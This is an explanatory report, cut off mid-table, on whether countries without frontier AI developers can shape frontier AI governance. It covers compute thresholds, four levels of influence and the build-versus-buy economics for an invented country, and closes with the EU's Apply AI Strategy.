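# Can countries without frontier AI developers shape how frontier AI is governed? The evidence, and the EU's strategy of gaining from AI use

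## Who builds frontier AI, and what influence over it would mean

A few companies in the United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Almost every country uses these models and is exposed to their risks, such as help with cyberattacks. Frontier AI governance consists of the laws, tests, standards and voluntary promises that affect how these companies train, check and release their models. The US and Chinese governments can give orders to the companies on their own territory, but other governments mostly cannot. Those other governments must decide whether to put their money into building AI or using it, and work out whether they can affect what the developers do at all.

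### Frontier models and their developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The EU's AI Act of 2024 calls a model "general-purpose" if it can do many different tasks and other companies can build it into their own products. As Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, generality is about the range of tasks a model can do, while "frontier" compares it with the other models of its day. A model can therefore fall behind the frontier when more capable ones are released, even if it hasn't changed.

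Laws need a precise threshold, and California and the EU both base theirs on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue are "large" frontier developers and have heavier duties. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. Compute is only a rough proxy for capability, and as chips improve, more models cross a fixed threshold, including some that are far from the best. California's technology department must therefore recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definitions, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer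 Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill.

The leading public models in December 2026 come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies are a few months behind, and they publish many of their models as "open weights", meaning anyone with enough hardware can download the trained parameters and run the model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days by finding when a closed but publicly available model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, a level Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. Developers may well have reached these scores earlier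 with models they kept private, so the true gap could be wider.

Developers outside the United States and China are further behind. The closest is probably Mistral, a Paris company that released its Large 4 model in October 2026. Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that Artificial Analysis ranked it the best model from outside those two countries but gave it only 38 points on a second index, behind open models from four Chinese companies. Two weeks later, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi at 55 on the same index.

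The size of the training run explains some of the gap. Mistral trained the model on 4,000 Nvidia chips over roughly two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'* (Franzen, 2026). If each chip sustained about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a realistic rate for that generation, the run took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is a fifth of California's threshold, though above the EU's. According to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026), Mistral pitches to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI, and that pitch doesn't depend on having the best model overall.

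Canada's contender is Cohere, which sells AI to businesses. The federal government is putting $1.6 billion into it, in a funding round that could reach $7 billion, and the company has promised to stay Canadian (Potter, 2026, *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*). In September, Cohere signed a merger agreement with Germany's Aleph Alpha, which regulators had not yet approved when Potter reported on it (2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). Cohere plans headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin. Companies like these can give a country a model it controls, but not one at the frontier. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no country in this position can match American or Chinese capabilities alone.

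### What counts as a middle power

Such countries are usually called "middle powers", though scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. *The Middle Power Moment* (Patrick, 2026) traces the idea to the sixteenth-century Italian diplomat Giovanni Botero, who described a class of states between the great and the small that were strong enough to stand without help. Canadian and Australian diplomats revived the term in the 1940s, when they wanted a bigger role in the new United Nations. There is still no accepted list of middle powers, and some obvious candidates may not want the label. Patrick points out that Britain and France, for example, are former great powers with permanent seats on the Security Council.

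Robertson and Carr (2023), in *Is anyone a middle power?*, identify four definitions of a middle power, based on a state's role in international bodies, its rank in size or strength, its good behaviour, or its own claim to be one. They find problems with each. Ranking, which sounds the most objective, usually places Canada and Australia between eighth and fifteenth of 195 states, far above the middle. After examining six countries that claim the title, Robertson and Carr concluded that the term does not help explain how mid-sized states behave and that scholars should stop using it.

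Writers on AI have kept the term "middle power" but narrowed it. Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some power through its market, regional influence or rule-making. A jurisdiction hosts a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had, by July 30, 2026, trained a model above California's 10²⁶ compute threshold, according to outside estimates. This definition avoids most of the older dispute over the term because it depends on a country's place in one industry, not its rank or virtue. The resulting group is very mixed, with Kenya and Nigeria alongside Germany and Japan, and the EU as a member in its own right. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, focuses on a smaller, wealthier set of countries. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral and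 Cohere train general-purpose models, though below the threshold. One much larger training run could take either country out of the group.

Britain is harder to classify. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google's American parent, Alphabet. Whether Britain hosts a frontier developer therefore depends on whether DeepMind or Google counts as the developer. Schwab and colleagues include Britain among their twenty jurisdictions, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) also treats it as a middle power. That seems the better reading, since the parent company controls the money and makes the final decision on what the laboratory releases, and the parent answers to the US government. Still, many of the people who build a frontier model live and work under British law. Germany and Japan have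 nothing similar, so they may not be able to copy a British success.

### The layers of AI supply

AI reaches its users through a chain of suppliers, and a country can be weak at one point in the chain and strong at another. At the start of the chain, Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips for large AI models, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them with machines from ASML in the Netherlands. These companies get paid for their hardware whether or not the models that run on it make a profit. Next, cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft fill data centres with chips and rent out the computing capacity, and some of the money goes to whoever supplies the land and electricity.

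Model developers charge subscriptions or fees per "token", a fragment of text roughly the size of a short word. Moonshot, for example, charges $2 per million tokens that Kimi K3.1 Pro reads and $10 per million that it writes, which Willison notes is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's revenue in August 2026 was running at more than $65 billion a year, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026).

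Application companies build products, such as a tool that drafts medical letters, on another company's model. They pay the developer a fee and charge their own customers more than that. Users, such as a hospital that buys the tool, gain if their work gets done faster or better, though they earn nothing from AI itself. Across a whole economy, those gains could exceed what the suppliers earn.

It is not yet clear how income will be divided between these layers. Cloutier and colleagues discuss the fear that cheap open models will turn the model layer into a commodity business with thin margins. Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for its customers, was already handling more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, but the developers of those models may receive little of the income from this. A lot depends on the gap between the best systems and the cheap or open alternatives,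 which Winter-Levy (2026) calls the "frontier premium" in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*. A country without a developer can choose among suppliers when the gap is small, but is hurt by losing access to the best models when it is large.

The layers also matter for regulation. Developers determine a model's capabilities during training, and every application built on the model inherits them. A government can easily regulate the hospital and the company that sells it software, because its courts have jurisdiction over both. But the developer, which is in another country, can do the most to prevent a model from helping someone attack a power grid.

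### The means of influence

A government's most obvious leverage over such a company is access to its market. A state can let a developer sell only on certain conditions, as the EU does through the AI Act, which the Astralis Foundation describes as the first binding rules aimed at frontier companies. This works as long as the developer gains more from the market than it loses by meeting the conditions. Otherwise, the developer can keep its model out of the country.

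A government can also gain influence through testing expertise, without threatening anyone. If it employs people who can find dangerous faults in a model, developers have a reason to give them access. Britain took this approach when it set up the first AI safety institute. But developers who give access voluntarily can usually withdraw it.

Some countries hold a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that one or a few suppliers control and that nobody can quickly replace. The Dutch and Taiwanese positions in chipmaking are the standard examples. Winter-Levy argues that chokepoints are worth having in almost every technological future. But a country that uses one by holding back exports loses sales and risks retaliation.

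Governments can also get developers to listen by offering capital or energy. Developers need enormous amounts of money and electricity, and a government may have a sovereign wealth fund, spare power or the ability to grant building permits quickly. But a government can end up getting nothing in return for what it offers. Caffarra (2026), in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, attacks the proposal that Europe should give energy and permit incentives to American cloud companies in exchange for access to frontier models. She objects that its supporters would give up almost anything for that access.

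Finally, a country can bring others together. Singapore hosted a meeting where researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere agreed on priorities for AI safety research. Neither superpower could have hosted it as easily. Of the five means, this one takes the fewest resources, but it depends entirely on the participants' goodwill.

### Four levels of influence

Governments describe very different things as influence, from a speech at a summit to a binding law. It helps to separate four levels:

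1. **Taking part:** the country has a seat in the talks.
2. **Wording:** text that the country wanted gets into a rule or declaration.
3. **Changed conduct:** a developer does something differently.
4. **Costly change:** a developer makes a change that costs it money, time or competitive position, and that it would otherwise have avoided.

Norvia, an invented country, wants developers to test whether new models can attack power grids. Its minister speaks about grids at a summit (level 1). The summit's declaration includes a sentence on grid attacks that Norvia drafted (level 2). One developer then starts running Norvia's test and publishing the scores. The test takes an afternoon and every model passes, so the developer has changed its conduct but given up almost nothing (level 3). A year later, a new model fails. The developer delays the release for two months to fix the fault and loses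 some customers to a rival. Without Norvia's test, it would have released the model on schedule (level 4).

An attempt at influence does not have to pass through the levels in order. For example, a chip supplier could force a costly change without attending any summits. The levels measure how much a country changed a developer's behaviour, so whether the change was sensible has to be judged separately. A country could make a developer spend heavily on paperwork that makes nobody safer, and this would still count as a high level of influence.

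### The attribution problem

Norvia's story reaches level 4 only because of its last sentence, and outsiders can rarely check a claim like that in real life. The developer's own safety team might have found the same fault and already planned the delay, or the US government might have asked for it out of concern for American power grids. In either case, Norvia would see the same two-month delay, and its minister would probably claim credit for it.

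In real cases, too, it is hard to tell whether a law changed a company's behavior. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they manage catastrophic risks. Yet the California Legislature states in the bill's findings that the major developers had already adopted this practice voluntarily. A company that published a framework after the law passed may have been continuing what it already did, though the law added a common standard and a penalty for stopping. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, also from 2025, calls for a similar document, so even a company that did change its behavior could have been responding to the California law, the EU code or both.

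Orders from a developer's home government can also be mistaken for foreign influence. According to Winter-Levy, in June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models, and OpenAI limited access to its newest one under apparent pressure from the administration. A foreign government that had been asking for slower, more cautious releases would have got roughly what it wanted, but for unrelated reasons. Real foreign influence can also be overlooked, because a developer may anticipate a foreign rule and quietly adjust a year ahead, so that the rule appears to have changed nothing.

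If a developer refused a change before a rule existed, made it soon afterwards, and made it only where the rule applied, the rule is the likely cause (although a change in one market leaves the model elsewhere as it was). Resistance is also a good sign that a rule has influence, because companies seldom fight a duty that doesn't burden them. Anthropic supported Senate Bill 53, so its compliance is weak evidence of the law's power over it. Business groups opposed the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators addressed opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits, which were due to start in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Those were probably the parts that would have burdened developers.

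## The argument for using AI rather than building or steering it

Foreign governments struggle to influence frontier AI developers, and find it even harder to prove that they have. Some economists and policy analysts conclude that these governments should focus on using AI instead. They argue that a country gains more from using AI well than from building frontier models, and that outsiders cannot steer the companies that build them. A government can accept one claim without the other. For example, it could buy all its AI from abroad and still regulate the sellers.

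### Ding's theory of diffusion

The historical evidence for focusing on AI use comes mainly from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding asks why some countries pulled ahead of their rivals during past industrial revolutions. He argues that general-purpose technologies mattered more than dominating the new industries of the day and taking the early profits, which is the usual explanation. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving and have uses in almost every industry. They raise growth slowly, often decades after the invention, because firms first have to reorganise their work. Most of the benefit goes to the country that spreads the technology most widely, even if it was invented elsewhere. To spread it, a country needs many competent engineers more than a few brilliant scientists.

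Ding tests the theory on three periods. In the first industrial revolution, he credits Britain's lead less to its cotton mills than to the spread of iron machinery through many trades, which a large pool of skilled mechanics made possible. In the decades before the First World War, Germany dominated synthetic dyes and other chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding argues that this happened because American manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another. In the 1980s, Japan took much of the world market for consumer electronics and memory chips but didn't overtake the United States, as many Americans had expected it to. Ding credits the faster spread of computers through American business, helped by universities that trained far more software engineers.

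Three cases are not many, and each has rival explanations. The economic historian Gavin Wright showed in *The Origins of American Industrial Success* (1990) that American manufactured exports relied unusually heavily on the country's minerals and other natural resources. Japan's slowdown in the 1990s followed a crash in land and share prices and a long banking crisis, which would have hurt growth however many computers Japanese firms had bought. Ding's focus on growth also leaves out the influence a country can gain by dominating an industry. Taiwan's influence today comes from making advanced chips rather than from using them well.

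Ding's theory is also harder to apply to middle powers, because it explains contests between great powers, whose winners could make the technology as well as use it. Britain built its own steam engines, and the United States built its own computers. A factory that imported a machine could also keep it, whereas most firms use frontier AI over the internet, where the seller can stop the service at any time. The theory therefore gives good reason to think that growth comes from using a technology, but it doesn't show that a country can safely rely on importing it.

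### Buying frontier AI

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has done the most to apply this reasoning to AI. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In the version published by the Foundation for American Innovation, they write that middle powers are well placed to do this because, unlike the poorest countries, they have working bureaucracies and industries for AI to transform.

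In *Import Imperatives*, an essay from early 2026, Leicht sets out how a country should get the AI it adapts. He first argues that second-best models may not be enough. A firm with weaker AI can lose customers to a foreign rival with a stronger model. A ministry may be overwhelmed by regulatory filings and legal challenges that its opponents produce with better tools, and criminals may attack hospitals with models more capable than those defending them. But he thinks middle powers have almost no chance of building the best models, because they are short of capital, energy and chips, and those models keep improving. Under their most ambitious plans, they would match the computing capacity that the United States had a year earlier.

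Leicht has a different worry about national champions such as Mistral, which is that they can fail slowly. A government that has put a few hundred million into a domestic developer will be tempted to wait another year for results, and may protect its investment by pushing public bodies and firms to use an inferior product. He would give these companies limited support and no special protection.

He also considers ordinary subscriptions too fragile for something a whole economy depends on, since the developer can change the terms. He recommends "compute for access" deals, in which a country hosts data centres and the developer guarantees access to its models for the government and local firms. Such deals should guard against three dangers. The first is that a supplier raises prices or offers a weaker model, so customers' software should work with models from several companies. The second is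 that computing capacity runs short and a supplier keeps it for its own training runs or its home customers. Nobody can stockpile AI, so a country should draw on data centres in several places with different owners. The third is that a foreign government ends access altogether. As a fallback, Leicht suggests a few secure facilities for national security work and a developer, based in an allied country, that stays a little behind the frontier.

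The economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo doubt that the best model matters so much, but they give similar advice. In *Three theses on AI value capture* (2026), they argue that model developers will find it hard to keep the profits from their work. Facebook users stay because their friends are there, but a company can switch AI suppliers by editing a configuration file. Developers must also spend what they earn on the next model. The British company EMI had the same problem after it invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its engineer won a Nobel prize in 1979, but EMI had put its revenue from the scanner into staying ahead of competitors, and by 1980 it needed rescuing.

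The gains should then go to chip suppliers, who face little competition, and to organisations that learn to use AI. Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of a tax authority looking for fraud. Models can already find suspicious returns, but an official still has to justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a newer model does little to speed that up. Technology alone has produced disappointing results before. The United States spent $27 billion from 2009 on digitising hospital records, but more than a decade later doctors were spending about half their day filling them in.

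This reasoning assumes that developers keep competing. To ensure they do, Garicano and Saa-Requejo want middle powers to fund a shared open-weight model one or two steps behind the frontier. This is an odd proposal if models are becoming a cheap commodity, but they defend it as insurance in case one supplier dominates the market or a government rations access. They and Leicht agree on buying AI and on having a fallback, but disagree about how much a country loses by being six months behind. A tax office would probably lose little, while a bank could lose a great deal if it were attacked with a model that finds software flaws faster than the bank's own model does.

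### The case against steering

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, also from early 2026, argues that outsiders should stop trying to affect development. It addresses AI safety advocates, who mostly reason that the worst risks arise when companies develop new models. Since that happens in the United States and China, they conclude that work in any other country has to change what those two do. Advocates have therefore backed laws in Europe, asked governments to press Washington and Beijing, campaigned for treaties, and in one case set out a plan for middle powers to threaten an ally with the sabotage of critical digital infrastructure. Leicht also counts European market rules as attempts to steer development because, although they formally only set conditions for selling a model, no developer wants to build a separate one for Europe.

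He then argues that these attempts are faltering. The EU has delayed enforcement of parts of the AI Act several times, and its officials move more slowly than the technology. Leicht has a higher opinion of the safety chapter in the Code of Practice, but he expects it to hold only while it is easy to follow, because a developer that finds a duty too burdensome can ask the US administration to intervene. On the four levels of influence, he is in effect predicting that the EU may reach level 3 but not level 4. He also doubts that the transparency Europe has gained adds much beyond California's Senate Bill 53. He believes most of the powerful people who make decisions on AI haven't heard of the campaign at the United Nations for "red lines" that AI must not cross. Even if they had, he argues, the UN could not impose limits on a major power that rejected them.

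Leicht expects steering to get harder. He argues that a law that uses a large consumer market to change how foreign companies behave works best when few politicians are paying attention. Officials agree on technical rules, companies hire staff to comply, and by the time opposition forms, the law is hard to remove. He thinks this may explain the success of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. AI now gets too much attention for this to happen again. Governments see it as a strategic asset, and the US administration watches closely for foreign rules that bind American companies. Leicht does not expect a Democratic president to welcome such rules either.

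Finally, Leicht argues that even failed attempts do harm. American opponents can dismiss safety measures as "European-style" regulation. Advocates in middle powers ask their own governments to use scarce bargaining power for a benefit to the whole world, and some have hesitated to support European computing capacity because it might add another competitor to the race. Leicht thinks this has reduced the advocates' influence over problems that middle powers could solve themselves, such as defending against criminals who use AI.

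The evidence for these steps is uneven. It is hard to dispute that a single country cannot write UN rules against American opposition. The claim about the Code of Practice was a forecast, made before the EU had tried to enforce a burdensome duty against a developer determined to resist it. Even an unpopular law can change behaviour. Leicht bases the claim of damaged credibility on his reading of the political mood and doesn't measure the damage.

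The Astralis Foundation also expects the first AI systems that can automate AI research to come from the United States or China, but it still sees roles for middle powers in supplying chips, hosting data centres, testing models as independent evaluators, and checking compliance with international agreements as neutral parties. The foundation expects to spend around $10 million on work in this area. Testing and verification avoid one of Leicht's objections, because the great powers may want these services. A developer can benefit from a competent outside test, and the United States and China would each have reason to distrust the other's inspectors. But verification depends on the two countries first agreeing on something worth verifying, and an evaluator that finds a fault may have no power to stop a release.

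The two sides are closer than the title of Leicht's essay suggests. Leicht is one of the six advisers to the Astralis programme, and he accepts that middle powers might affect development again if they first became stronger. He mostly disagrees about the order of those steps.

### Four scenarios

How much a country should rely on adoption also depends on how AI develops. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy reduce the possibilities to two variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the size of the frontier premium. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small premium gives four scenarios, each favouring a different strategy.

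In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the premium is large. A few American companies have systems that nobody else can copy, partly because they have learned to prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. The US government restricts access for security reasons. A plan to adopt the best AI is of little use to a country that can't get it. The authors therefore advise countries to find a position in the supply chain, or some other mutual dependence, that makes the US reluctant to cut them off.

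In "Tiered Access", where progress is slow and the premium is large, suppliers still decide who gets the best models, but governments have time to negotiate for access. Once they have it, they benefit from adoption. In "Transform or Die", where progress is fast and the premium is small, almost anyone can get a good model, and countries differ in how quickly they reorganise around it. Adoption is then the winning strategy, and slow adopters suffer badly. Adoption succeeds most easily in "Adopt for Advantage", where progress is slow and the premium is small. A country there has cheap models and years to train its workers, much as in Ding's historical cases.

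By one measure the premium was small in December 2026, since Moonshot's open-weight Kimi model was about three months behind the best public one. But the faster models improve, the larger the gap in capability that a three-month lag represents. If progress sped up, the world could move from "Transform or Die" to "Chokepoint World" even if open developers stayed three months behind. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy acknowledge that the variables affect each other, and they warn against waiting for certainty. Their examples of bets that paid off, Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the 1980s and China's in electric vehicles in the 2010s, were both bets on making products.

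### What a frontier developer costs

Outsiders can now see these costs in detail because Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. In the third quarter of 2026, it had $17 billion in revenue and $17.5 billion in operating expenses, up from $10.6 billion in expenses the quarter before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) imply costs of about $34.5 billion for the nine months to September. At the third quarter's rate, a full year would cost $70 billion. The quarter's expenses include $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations and $5 billion for compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, nearly all of it on compute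 and infrastructure.

Part of this money pays for serving customers, but research and development alone came to $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, more than Merck or Eli Lilly spent, according to R&D World. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites reported costs of $34 billion for OpenAI in 2025, against revenue of $13 billion.

A newcomer would have to build what these companies already have. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that a joint frontier project by allied democracies would cost $500 billion over four years. The largest item is $275–300 billion for about three million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them. Renting computing capacity until those are ready would cost roughly $25 billion, and buying existing companies for their staff and technology another $25 billion. Pay would cost $65 billion, including hundreds of millions for each of about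 seven founders. A further $80 billion would go on energy subsidies, payments to regions that host data centres, and other measures to maintain public support. Leicht presents all these figures as order-of-magnitude guesses.

Governments have previously funded projects this large relative to their economies. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, and NASA's budget reached about 0.8% during the Apollo programme, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get*. A mid-sized country would have to spend a much larger share of its GDP on such a project.

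### A worked example: Norvia buys or builds

Suppose that Norvia, the invented country from the first section, has a GDP of €1 trillion. The figures for its economy are also invented, but the cost of the developer is Anthropic's. Norvia's firms and public bodies adopt foreign AI, which makes its annual output 2% higher than it would otherwise have been, a gain of €20 billion. It pays foreign AI suppliers €4 billion a year, leaving a net gain of €16 billion.

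The €4 billion figure is probably high, which favours the sceptics of importing. Eastmoney, a Chinese financial news site, reported in September 2026 that about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. If that share held in the third quarter, foreign customers were paying Anthropic about $23 billion a year. Norvia makes up a little over 1% of the world economy outside the United States, so its proportional share would be around €250 million. The €4 billion figure leaves room for other suppliers, heavier use in a rich country and growth.

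A developer that spent at the rate Anthropic did in the third quarter would cost Norvia about €61 billion a year, or 6% of GDP, assuming $1.15 to the euro. Research and development alone, at Anthropic's rate in the first half of 2026, would cost 1.7% of GDP. That is about twice what NASA spent as a share of the US economy during the Apollo program.

It would be a mistake, though, to set the €16 billion gain directly against the €61 billion cost. A Norvia that built its own model would still have to adopt it, and would get the same €20 billion if the model were equally good. Let *G* be the gain from use, *P* the payments to foreign suppliers, *C* the yearly cost of a developer and *R* its revenue from customers abroad. Then:

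- buying is worth *G* − *P*
- building is worth *G* − *C* + *R*

The gain from use is the same either way, so building is better only if the payments saved (*P*) plus the export income (*R*) exceed the cost of the developer (*C*). On the starting figures, they fall far short.

| Assumption (€ billion a year) | Buying | Building |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures, no exports | 16 | −41 |
| Developer earns as much abroad as Anthropic earns worldwide | 16 | 18 |
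| Norvia loses foreign AI and has no substitute | 0 | −41 |
| As above, but AI is worth 10% of GDP | 0 | 39 |
| Eighteen countries like Norvia share the cost | 16 | 17 |

As long as access is secure, the argument for using AI hardly depends on the size of the gain. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Models have improved greatly since then, but even on his figure Norvia would come out €2.6 billion ahead by buying AI.

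Exports could make building worthwhile, but only if Norvia's developer became one of the most successful companies in the world. The risk of losing access is not enough by itself if the gain from AI is 2% of GDP, because Norvia would do better to go without frontier AI than to pay €61 billion for its own. If AI were worth 10% of GDP, building would be worthwhile provided Norvia thought the chance of losing access in a given year was above roughly 60%. If an open-weight model preserved four-fifths of the €20 billion gain, losing access to frontier AI would cost Norvia almost nothing, because it would also stop paying the €4 billion.

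Sharing the cost between countries makes the most difference. Eighteen countries like Norvia would together have about the GDP of the EU, and the developer would cost them 0.3% of it, a smaller share than the Manhattan Project took at its peak. But the advantage is under €1 billion per country, and it assumes the project succeeds. If it might fail and leave its members buying foreign models anyway, they would need to be about 85% sure of reaching the frontier for building to be worthwhile. Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that Meta and xAI have struggled to keep up with almost unlimited resources. At Leicht's price of $125 billion a year, the bloc should build only if it also sees at least a one-in-eight chance each year of losing all access to foreign AI.

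That makes buying the better choice for one mid-sized country under most assumptions, and a much closer call for the EU as a whole.

### Dependence, profits and taxes

The calculation treats dependence as a yearly chance of losing access, but a supplier can use its position without cutting anyone off. Chatham House accepts that aligning with one AI superpower can be sensible, since it is quick and avoids the cost of development. But the junior partner has few options when the superpower's priorities change, and it may have to accept standards and values that its own public rejects. A supplier without competitors could also raise Norvia's bill from €4 billion to almost €20 billion before Norvia would be better off not buying. Buying from several companies protects against one of them raising prices, but offers much less protection against pressure from the US government if all of them are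 American.

Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, makes a related objection to a later proposal by Leicht to tie Europe's industrial data and skills to American models, which she expects would deepen Europe's dependence. Contracts can limit the damage. Garicano and Saa-Requejo observe that business agreements usually bar developers from training on customers' data. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that wide adoption also protects customers, because it makes cutting them off more expensive for the developer. But with wide adoption, customers also lose more if they are cut off, and a government acting on security grounds may not care about a developer's lost sales.

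Leicht would give up on importing if the best models conferred a decisive advantage and Washington couldn't be relied on to share them. *The Moonshot*, written just after the United States interrupted access to its leading models in June 2026, argues that a country would then need its own frontier system. A developer that stays a few months behind would not help, because followers learn by using and imitating the best public models, which would no longer be public. This undercuts the fallback in his earlier essay, a second-tier model, which protects well against high prices or a brief interruption but offers little protection against a lasting cut-off from much better models. Leicht still expected governments to refuse to pay for a frontier system, and recommended access deals as the realistic course.

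The objection that profits flow abroad looks weaker, at least for the developers' profits. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, so much of what its foreign customers pay goes to the companies that supply its computing power. Forethought also argues that AI creates value in combination with things such as factories and skilled staff, most of which are outside the United States. A country with steady access should therefore keep a large part of the gain. It could also buy shares in the developers once they are listed, which would give it some of their future profits but little say in how they behave.

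Taxes are a harder problem. Leicht notes that the US government can tax the winners and compensate workers who lose their jobs, while a middle power may be unable to tax the winners. Suppose Norvian firms replace staff who earn €10 billion a year with AI that costs €2 billion, and keep the other €8 billion as profit. If Norvia taxes wages at 40% and profits at 25%, its revenue from this activity falls from €4 billion to €2 billion. If the workers find new jobs at similar pay, the treasury recovers the lost revenue and the country is richer. If they don't, Norvia produces no more than before but pays €2 billion abroad for the AI, so its national income falls. The 2% gain in the worked example assumes that most of the workers find new jobs.

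Having a domestic developer would not solve this. If Norvian firms paid the €2 billion to that developer instead, and all of it were profit, the treasury would collect €500 million, a quarter of what it had lost.

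## The EU's Apply AI Strategy

The EU faces the same choice as Norvia on a much larger scale, and it has leaned towards using AI while still trying to build it. On October 8, 2025, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and runs most EU spending programmes, published a plan to get more firms and public bodies to use AI. The plan is a "communication", a statement of what the Commission intends to do, and does not bind companies or national governments.

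The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) starts from the finding that only 13.5% of EU businesses used AI. Among small and medium-sized firms, the share was 12.6%. Both figures come from a Eurostat survey of firms with at least ten employees. The survey counts a firm that uses one AI tool in one department the same as a firm that has rebuilt its production around AI, so it shows how many firms use AI but not how much they use it. *Boosting AI adoption in Europe's industries*, a paper from DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European association, puts the share in manufacturing and utilities at just over 10%.

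The Commission's explanations differ by sector. Small firms fear that AI is too complicated or too expensive. Hospitals lack good data and trained staff, while farmers worry about liability and losing control over decisions. Many of those the Commission consulted also complained of uncertainty about the AI Act.

### "AI first"

The European Commission wants organisations to adopt an "AI first policy", which its *Apply AI Strategy* web page describes as considering AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic or policy decisions, while weighing its benefits and risks. Before hiring more clerks to clear a backlog of building permits, for example, a town council would consider whether AI could check the applications. A council that didn't do this would face no penalty. The Commission plans to add advice on "AI first" policies to the European Interoperability Framework, its guidance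 on making public IT systems work together. It also gives all its own staff a generative AI tool called GPT@EC.

Virginia Dignum, a researcher in AI ethics, thinks this is the wrong place to start. She argues in *Apply AI* (Dignum, 2026) that an organisation should first ask what it is trying to achieve, for whom, and whether AI is the right means. She accepts that the Commission mentions weighing benefits and risks, but objects that a default in favour of AI puts the burden of proof on those who doubt it. The Commission's caveat doesn't really answer this objection. In practice the burden is light, because no official has to justify a decision to do without AI, but it would become heavier if governments turned the slogan into a rule.

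### Computing capacity from the AI Continent Action Plan

The strategy builds on the AI Continent Action Plan, which the Commission published in April 2025. That plan covered data, adoption, skills and simpler rules, but its largest promises concerned computing. It expanded a network of "AI Factories", public supercomputers with staff who help start-ups, small firms and researchers train or adapt models. The most powerful of these machines, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

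The Action Plan also proposed "AI Gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, which the EU, national governments and private investors would jointly fund. The Commission first planned up to five, with €20 billion in investment. In 2026 it opened a call for tenders for up to seven, according to a notice alongside the Commission's *Commission publishes call for evidence on an AI strategy*.

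Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 chips, so one gigafactory, with about 100,000 chips, could run 25 jobs of that size at once. Seven gigafactories would hold about 700,000 chips, less than a quarter of the three million that Leicht budgets for a joint frontier project. The gigafactories would help European companies that build or adapt models. They would do less for firms that only want to use a model, such as a dental practice that subscribes to an AI booking service, because those firms don't need a supercomputer.

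### Eleven sectors

The first of the three parts of the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) consists of "flagships", the Commission's main projects in ten industrial sectors and the public sector. The annexes give a target date for each flagship. The table shows one flagship per sector.

| Sector | Flagship | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare and pharmaceuticals | Screening centres that use AI | Q2 2027 |
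| Robotics | A scheme to bring robot developers and user industries together | From Q4 2025 |
| Manufacturing, engineering and construction | AI models and agents for manufacturing | Q4 2026 |
| Defence, security and space | Secure computing for training defence and space models | Q4 2026 |
| Mobility, transport and automotive | Self-driving services in selected cities | Q4 2026 |
| Electronic communications | A shared AI platform for telecom companies | Q4 2026 |
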